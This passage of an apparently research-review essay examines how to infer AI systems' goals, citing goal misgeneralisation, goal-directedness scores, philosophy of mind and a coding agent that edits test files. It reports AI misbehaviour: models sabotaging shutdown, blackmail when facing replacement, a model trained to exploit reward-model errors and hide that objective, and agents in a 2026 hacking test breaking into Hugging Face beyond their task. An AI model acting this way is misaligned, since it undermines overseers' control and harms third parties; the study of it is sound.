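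She then checks that the agent can either report honestly or tamper with the test file. An honest report is weak evidence about its goal if the agent had no permission to edit the file, and so is tampering if it never read the note. In separate runs, she can tell the agent to edit the file, and ask a copy of it whether the test is current. She runs the experiment after these checks. Its result can distinguish only between the goals on her list.

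### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" therefore predicted the same behaviour throughout training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

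This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, when a system remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so this was not simply a failure of capability. That doesn't prove it could recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, since its training had never required it to.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the experimenter needs to know how often. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by making the coin invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent, trained with the coin at the right, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure could be read as a fairly strong interest in coins. The difference between the two might only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding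 monsters, lava and getting stuck.

"Go to the right" was also too vague, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which goal it had by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour more than the shape.

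In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But the agent would make much the same detours if it falsely believed that every key would be useful. The same alternative explanation applied to the language model that picked up useless keys in text mazes.

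To justify attributing a different goal to an agent, the researchers compared two kinds of explanation for its path through a small grid. In the first, the agent is trying to reach some square, and the calculation averages over all the possible squares. In the second, the agent follows a fixed policy with no goal, and the calculation averages over policies. The researchers treated the two kinds as equally likely at the start. The path of an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position then had a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and was lost elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that useful prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

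Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. An experimenter who knows how a system was trained can find rival goals by considering what always accompanied the reward, such as the right-hand end of the level.

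### Unable or unwilling

A language model that doesn't pursue a goal may lack the ability, and this is harder to check than whether an agent can jump over a pit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured what models could do separately from what they did. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

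goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, the model is given three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each measurement of a block's height has a random error of about 10%, so a careful model will measure each block several times. In a separate task, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The simulation gives the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

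With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2.3, or 0.65. If a second model measures so badly that it could average at most 16.5 cm, and it does average that, its goal-directedness is 1, even though its towers are no taller.

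The second task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as close in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In the third, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and often inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times at each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks. Prompts urging the models to try hard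 helped only somewhat.

Calling these models unwilling may go too far, because keeping several jobs in mind at once is arguably an ability too, and the separate tasks don't measure it. The researchers partly answer this objection by reporting that the shortfall was distinct from the way models get worse as a conversation lengthens. A low score also doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead. It may have been aiming to finish quickly, or it may have had no particular goal.

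The study also left out models that reason before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. Since such models now do most of the difficult work, the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The method is still useful for the fourth step of a test because it quantifies what the system could have done.

### An objective planted on purpose

Nobody told the CoinRun agent to go right, so the researchers had no known goal to check their conclusion against. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a known goal by training it to do whatever reward models rate highly, including things they rate highly by mistake. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting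 all but five of the mistakes. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and its training data, and all three found the objective. They used interpretability tools, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. With so few teams, we can't tell how much each kind of access contributed. The training data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents about the mistakes the model was exploiting. An auditor of an ordinary model can't count on having such documents.

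The model also exploited mistakes that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is the best evidence that it had learned something general. Separate habits for each of the 47 rewarded mistakes would not explain why it exploited the other five.

The goal "do whatever reward models like" is as generic as a desire to please the user, and it predicts behaviour only when combined with beliefs about what reward models like. Marks and colleagues had planted those beliefs, so they knew what the model had read about reward models. The mistakes that reward models supposedly made were also so odd that most other goals would not lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an ordinary model would show each of the five omitted quirks independently with probability 0.05, and a model with the goal would do so with probability 0.5. Seeing exactly three of the five would then favour the hypothesis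 that the model has the goal by about 277 to 1.

A rival explanation is that the model produces the behaviour just because it has read about it. It might have learned from the documents that chatbots put chocolate in recipes, and imitate them without caring what reward models like. An experimenter can test this by giving the model convincing evidence that reward models now dislike chocolate. A model that aims to please reward models should then leave chocolate out, while one that is copying other chatbots has no reason to change.

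### Do models that resist shutdown want to survive?

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* is a 2025 post by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It explains that models learn in training to get around obstacles, and that researchers have long predicted capable models would treat shutdown as an obstacle. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and sometimes did so even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

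One explanation is that o3 wanted to keep existing. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggest instead that the user had asked for two incompatible things and the model didn't know which took priority. They rebuilt the experiment and varied it, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of three goals, the table compares their results with the behavior expected if that goal were the model's strongest.

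| Version of the experiment | Stay in existence | Finish the maths | Follow instructions | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the maths | Resist | Resist | Unclear | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to allow shutdown | Resist | Resist | Probably comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority | Resist | Resist | Comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | Resist | Resist | Comply | 100% |
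| Shutdown only after the maths | Resist | Comply | Comply | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs. The researchers also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and both complied in every one of at least 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including saving work or trying to submit answers early, so the 93% of runs in the first row where Gemini didn't comply did not necessarily involve sabotage. Palisade's measure counted only successful sabotage.

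These results are strong evidence against a desire to survive that outweighs clear instructions, at least for these three models in this environment. They also count against an overriding desire to finish the maths. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3%. But a weaker desire to survive that gives way to clear instructions would produce the same results, and the researchers accept that they haven't ruled one out.

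The models may also not have believed that anything would happen to them. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the first version, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The second version had fewer failures, but Gemini considered this in 89% of them. A model that treats the threat as part of a puzzle has no reason to resist it, even if it has a goal of survival. The perfect compliance when the researchers threatened to wipe the model is therefore weaker evidence against such a goal than it looks.

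Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind's researchers also found Palisade's clearer prompts less effective than their own, so the teams disagree less about the behaviour than about how to interpret it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* presents Palisade's fuller results, from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete the task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

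A reader of the DeepMind post objected that it didn't matter whether the model had a survival drive. He worried that a model might work out that staying on helps with almost any task, even if explicit instructions currently outweigh that reasoning. Developers can forbid resistance to shutdown in a prompt, but they can't list every harmful action that might be useful. The reply distinguished a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from one that has learned to protect itself in any task. The reader answered that both come from the same reasoning, and that a more capable model would apply it more widely.

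In the last row of the table, no model resisted after finishing the maths. A model that had learned to protect itself regardless of the task should sometimes have done so. This supports the narrower explanation for these models, but it doesn't address the reader's worry about models that plan further ahead and expect to have more tasks.

The finding also may not apply to other experiments. In tests by Anthropic, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post, this continued when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts, so ambiguity about priorities is a less convincing explanation for the blackmail. Anyone who infers a desire for self-preservation from these tests would still have to separate it from the other goals the models had in them.

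### Judging motives after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside judgement of the agents' motives. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

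Each agent's task was to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. Part of the evidence was a classification of the reasons 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

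| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% seemed primarily interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records in order to learn about the scorer.

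The agents' behavior supports the conclusion better than the counts do. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution. Within hours of setting up the board, they had also worked out how to produce the flags. Agents that wanted only the right answer could have submitted it and stopped, but these agents carried on because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way.

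The belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so submitting the flag would have been enough. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked would have concluded that they couldn't have been trying to pass. But their reasoning shows that they believed the check existed, and given that belief, "wants to pass" explains why they kept going. They also knew what they were allowed to do. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

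A desire to help other agents is harder to assess. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. But many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. One judged that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Volunteering would be stronger evidence if the agent still had a good chance of passing. One agent that had prepared an experiment for the others' benefit cancelled it after deciding the risk to its own task was too high. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR didn't investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

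METR acknowledged weaknesses in its analysis. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so other AI agents classified the motives, and METR had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied.

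The most serious gap is that nobody could run the experiment that would separate the two possible goals. The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident and METR could not query. With access to that model, an investigator could have repeated the task after convincing the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass should then have submitted the flag and stopped, while agents that wanted to break into things for its own sake should have continued. The incident includes one rough version of this test. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped Hugging Face's systems would give it control over the program it had to exploit, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of time.

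### Looking inside

Internal evidence may help when a behavioural test is impossible, or when the system is likely to recognise one. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation and helped to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This supports the conclusion that training had not produced an interest in coins.

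However, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the end wall. The agent kept going every time, though someone who had examined only the critic would have predicted that it would stop there or come back after passing through. The critic was a real part of the system and its estimates were easy to interpret, but they didn't reveal what determined the agent's moves.

Xu and Rivera looked for goal-directedness in the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained some copies with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on only one random token in each text. They compared the two kinds of copy to goals with frequent rewards and goals with rare rewards, which might require more planning. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart from their activity on one set of maths problems. It correctly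 ranked models trained on a different set, placing those with feedback on ten tokens in the middle.

This shows that a training method can leave a detectable trace. It is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier detected how sparse the feedback had been, and a model can receive sparse feedback without learning to plan. Even a perfect version of this test would only indicate that a model was pursuing some goal, not which one.

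Researchers get stronger evidence by changing an internal state and seeing whether behaviour changes with it, as Gilg and colleagues did when they altered Gemma's choice of tasks. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses two newer candidates for states that resemble intentions. One is the *function vector*, an internal pattern that forms when a model is given a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and that can make the model perform that task. The other appears when a model writes a rhyming couplet. Researchers traced the steps and found that the model can represent the final word well before writing it.

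Friedman and Duede describe the assessment of the philosopher Williams, who thinks that the model's internal state and a person's intention can both represent an abstract outcome some way ahead and help bring it about. He doubts that the model commits to an outcome as a person does, because a rhyme it didn't choose can keep influencing the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and choose plans that leave it open. An experimenter can't tell a half-hearted commitment from a sensible fallback by examining the rhyme alone, so she would have to see what the model does when its first plan fails.

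Friedman and Duede argue that an internal state may fit several descriptions, and that only behaviour in varied circumstances can show which is right. Suppose a probe finds a state that tracks whether a sentence is true. The state might be a belief, or it might be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide action and fit reasonably well with other states of the same kind. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief should respond only to evidence, so an experimenter has to vary both the stakes and the evidence to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede also mention an early probe for truth that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, which showed that it had not found a general representation of truth.

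Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense objects through a weak electric field, and researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, scientists learned that prey produces much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation.

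Their case for using behaviour to interpret internal findings is convincing. They also suggest that scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions from behaviour while largely ignoring whether models have mental states. This is less convincing when two motives lead to the same behaviour in every situation an experimenter can safely create, or when a model behaves differently because it has noticed a test. They acknowledge that researchers will have to design around the second possibility.

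An experimenter can also use an internal finding to form rival hypotheses. Suppose a probe finds a pattern in the coding agent that becomes active whenever a test fails. The pattern might represent a low score or a fault in the program. The experimenter could weaken the pattern and run the agent on two tasks, one with a bug it can repair and one with a bug it can't. If the pattern represents a low score, and the agent also repairs programs for other reasons, the agent should tamper with fewer tests and still repair the first bug. If the pattern represents a fault in the program, the agent should be more likely to leave the first bug unrepaired.

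## Deciding when to stop attributing goals

An experimenter may change a coding agent's behaviour by weakening a pattern inside it and still not need to attribute a goal to the agent. A fixed rule, such as "edit the test file after three failed repairs", might predict everything she has seen. Even if a goal predicts more than the rule, she may not know whether it belongs to the model or to a character the model is playing. The goal may also fail to predict anything about the agent's behaviour outside the laboratory.

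### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining behaviour. A *device* responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, and an *agent* does what best serves a goal. An observer can describe any system either way, so the paper calculates which description better explains what the system did.

The system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, it reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. There are six kinds of square and four possible moves, so a device needs a response for each of 24 situations. That allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different devices, not counting those that sometimes make mistakes. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and it takes one of the best available steps except when it makes a mistake.

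The observer doesn't know which device or which agent she might be watching, so she averages. For every device, she works out the probability of the recorded moves, and she takes the average of these, weighted by how likely she thought each device was beforehand. This average is the device *mixture*, M_d. The agent mixture, M_g, is the same kind of average over the four balloons and every possible rate of mistakes. If she starts by giving agents and devices a probability of 50% each, Bayes' rule gives

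probability that it is an agent = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Almost any path has some device that fits it, but most devices fit it badly, which lowers the average. The odds below follow from the researchers' results.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
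| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon it led to was much harder to reach. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the evidence favours the device explanation by about a trillion to 1. If she allows occasional changes, it favours the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to 1.

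The method can favor a poor explanation when the alternative is worse. It labeled the random movement a device, but choosing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 predicts the 100 steps about 20 times better than the device mixture does. The result also depends on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues note that one might want to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but their list included only goals about balloons.

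A system that only reacts can still be easier to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that proposes moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

A thermostat is close to the borderline for attributing goals. The device explanation is "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating", and the agent explanation is "keep the room close to the setting". They are about equally simple and predict the same switching, so an observer who starts by giving each a 50% probability will stay near 50% however long she watches, and she can drop the goal without making her predictions worse.

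Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" sets an easier test. Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that, for Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of some data than the "bit map", which records every detail. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions. A record of a thermostat's switch every minute for 30 days has 43,200 entries. Given the temperatures, "it wants the room at 19 °C" can replace all the entries. This description is much more efficient than the bit map, but no more efficient than "it heats below 19 °C". The thermostat's goal therefore does well when compared with the full physical detail, as in Dennett's test, but not when compared with simple rules, as in Orseau and colleagues' test.

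An experimenter can also intervene by changing the effects of a system's actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and others (2023), under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. Suppose an electrician rewires the heating so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat would keep cooling a cold room, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would notice and switch the heating off.

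### The model, the session or the character

If a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate and it writes that it wants gold, few people would conclude that the model wants gold. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others have argued that a chatbot's conversation in general can be understood as role play. On this view, the helpful assistant is also a character, and its wish to help has the same status as the pirate's wish for gold. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) examines what consciousness could mean for such disembodied entities.

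One objection is that role play seems to need a player. The model plays the pirate well and stops when the user asks it to, and an obvious candidate explanation is that it wants to do what the user asked. A defender of the view can reply that training simply made the model continue texts in fitting ways. This reply treats the model as a device instead of an agent, so an observer can test it by comparing the predictions of the two explanations. The pirate's greed may also matter in practice if the model can use tools, because the model could then commit a real theft while in character.

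The philosopher David Chalmers tries to avoid the question of whether these desires are genuine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he says that a system has a *quasi-desire* for something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. If a model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, we can expect it to give that solution, whether or not it has real desires.

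Chalmers thinks that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a copy running on a particular machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart that a shopper can rely on even though many computers in different places may maintain it. This view is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's reply that each conversation is a separate agent.

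*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Orseau and colleagues' comparison partly answers this objection. A short list of rules for turning statements into questions predicts ELIZA's replies better than attributing a desire does, and nobody has such a list for a modern model. A system might also behave too inconsistently to interpret at all. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that a model may lack quasi-desires in areas where it is inconsistent.

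The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting character exists. Ten replies in one conversation may come from ten data centres, and he says only the text of the conversation connects them. Keeling and Street answer that copies of the same model are like a doctor and a replacement with identical memories and dispositions. They accept that this comparison doesn't cover services that send some questions to a smaller model. Their main answer is that the character arises from the exchange between user and model, as each tries to predict the other, and was never inside a model.

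Keeling and Street give the example of a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. The Queen's dislike of bards who speak out of turn predicts the game far better than facts about Roberta's neurons. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because the minds of the two players explain the game more simply than the minds of two players and two characters. They think it is plausible that chatbot characters do have minds. But suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate. If the model's desire to do what the user asked predicts the conversation as well as the pirate's own desires do, their reason for denying that the Queen has a mind applies to the pirate too.

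Which behaviour counts as evidence depends on whether the goal belongs to the model, a session or a character. If it belongs to the model, everything the model does in any session or role is relevant. If it belongs to a session, other sessions show only what similar agents tend to do. If it belongs to a character, the observer needs passages in which the model is playing that character. Gilg and colleagues studied an "evil" character whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the ordinary assistant's. An observer who pooled the two might conclude that the model had no preferences. The character may also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies this drift using 20 invented users with 20 topics each.

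Suppose a coding agent has one chance to tamper with a test in each of 1,000 sessions, and does so in 100 of them. It may have a 10% tendency to tamper in every session, or it may have acquired a goal in those 100 sessions that it lacks in the rest. To find out which, the experimenter can give it a second chance in each of the 100 sessions. If the tendency is the same in every session, the agent will tamper again in about 10 of them, but if it acquired a goal, it will do so in nearly all of them. The agent might also repeat itself just because it can see what it did before. To check for this, the experimenter can insert a false record of tampering into some new sessions and see how often the agent then tampers.

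### Situations unlike those observed

An observer may know a system's goal exactly and still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much she can infer from past behaviour. They assume that an AI has a *world model*, an account of what causes what, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning its world model correctly predicts the results of every action in the environment where the observer has watched it. She can see the situations, the actions and the resulting utility, but not the world model.

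In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. In the observed population, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of them recover with A and half of them with B. Among the other patients, a third recover whichever treatment they get. A therefore works for 60% of patients overall and B for 40%, and the AI knows this.

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the treatments work in the 60% of the population who would not have reached it naturally. A might help none of them or all of them, so its success rate will be somewhere from 40% to 100%. For B, the range is 20% to 80%. An AI that believes A would now help 80% of patients and B 20% would choose A, while one that believes A would help 40% and B 80% would choose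 B. Both AIs want patients to recover, and they would have behaved identically until then.

The main theorem generalises the example. When an outside intervention fixes some feature of the environment, an observer can rule out an action if and only if some other action does better under every world model that fits the data. Otherwise, the action would be best under some model that the AI might have.

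The prediction gets easier when the new situation resembles common old ones. If 80% of the original patients had been at the required blood pressure, and the treatments had worked on them as before, A would help at least 80% in the new situation and B at most 60%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. In this example, she can be sure whenever the share is above two thirds. Watching an AI that is grounded in several environments also narrows the range, as does knowing more about what causes what. But if she and the AI know only that something has changed, not how, she can't rule out any action, however much data she has.

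Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows how much better the AI might believe A is than B in the new situation, measured as a difference in expected utility. A negative number means the AI would believe B is better.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants patients to recover | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Its world model may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | 0.88 |
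| It wants something that accompanies recovery at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| It wants something with no known connection to recovery | −1 | 1 |

The last two rows usually describe the situation of an observer trying to infer a system's goal, because she doesn't know exactly what that goal is. In the last row, nothing the AI has done helps to predict its choice.

Behaviour cannot justify some attributions, even in familiar situations. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never show that an AI intends to be unfair, in the sense of believing that a patient's result would have been different if the patient had belonged to another group. They conclude that their results support building AI with known world models, or finding ways to infer the models it has. The limits apply to behaviour alone, so an observer who can measure the AI's beliefs in another way may be able to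 infer more.

### Should anyone attribute desires to language models at all?

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call people *deflationists* if they reject every attribution of mental states to language models, and *inflationists* if they accept at least some. They reply to two kinds of deflationist argument and defend what they call modest inflationism.

One deflationist argument is that models fail when a problem changes slightly. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark,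 although the Ark was Noah's. A failure can also have an irrelevant cause. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive words in chunks of several letters.

These replies show that one failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing. But Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently bad pattern of errors would count against attributing the ability. When an observer has attributed a goal, such a pattern may only mean that they described the goal too broadly.

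Another deflationist argument is that developers train models to predict the next word, so we don't need desires to explain what the models write. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that an account of someone's neurons doesn't usually refute an account of her desires, and the same may be true of a model. They add that "it is predicting the next word" would explain any output equally well, so it doesn't predict one output over another. This explanation has the same fault as a vacuous goal. A more specific claim, such as that the model is matching superficial patterns, makes predictions and can compete with a goal as an explanation.

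Some deflationists argue that models lack something that mental states require. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "I want to help" has not told anyone what it wants. But an observer could still ask why a coding agent deleted a test, because the deletion is evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent's words mean. Bender and others make an argument similar to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, and Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may learn to represent people's intentions when developers train them on human feedback, and that it is difficult to show they don't.

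Modest inflationists attribute beliefs and desires to a model when an undemanding account of these states, such as representationalism, applies to it, but they are much more cautious about attributing consciousness. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the objection that this is trivial, because anyone can define "desire" so loosely that a model has one. They answer that a good undemanding account picks out a real and simple kind of mental state, even if human desires involve more. A deflationist can fairly respond that the dispute is about whether this simple kind of state is mental. Grzankowski and colleagues also count people's widespread habit of attributing minds to chatbots as some evidence. This evidence is weak because, as they concede, simple chatbots such as ELIZA can fool people.

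Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better test scores are unlikely to end them. We can speak of quasi-desires to predict a model without deciding whether it has real desires, but we need to decide that before we blame the model or protect its interests.

### A stopping rule

A practitioner can set that dispute aside and keep an attribution only while it predicts new behaviour better than the best explanation she can find that doesn't mention a goal. She should broaden the goal only as far as the broader version adds correct predictions.

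Suppose a coding agent often edits test files after three failed repairs. It may do this out of habit, or because it wants its programs to pass the tests. To compare these explanations, a practitioner locks the test files in ten new tasks. An agent that wants to pass might now write a program that simply prints the expected answers. She puts the probability of this in each task at 60% if the agent has the goal and 5% if it has only the habit, which doesn't include printing answers. If the agent prints the answers in six of the ten tasks, that result is about 94,000 times as likely under the goal explanation as under the habit explanation, so she keeps attributing the goal.

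She now considers a broader goal, that the agent wants a high score from whoever is grading it. In ten more tasks, she tells the agent that a person will grade its written report and that nobody will run the tests. The broader goal predicts that it will exaggerate in 60% of its reports, and the narrower one predicts 10%. If it exaggerates in only one of the ten, that result is about 246 times as likely under the narrower goal, so she should stop at "wants its programs to pass the tests" and record which model, roles and kinds of task her evidence covers.

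### What can be said against the rule

Stopping at a narrow goal can be a mistake if nobody has tested the broader one. Before anyone moved the coin in CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the right" predicted the agent's behavior equally well, so the rule gave no reason to prefer either. In such a case, the practitioner should report both goals and the test that would distinguish them. Under the rule, she should not rely on the broader goal yet, but it may still be correct.

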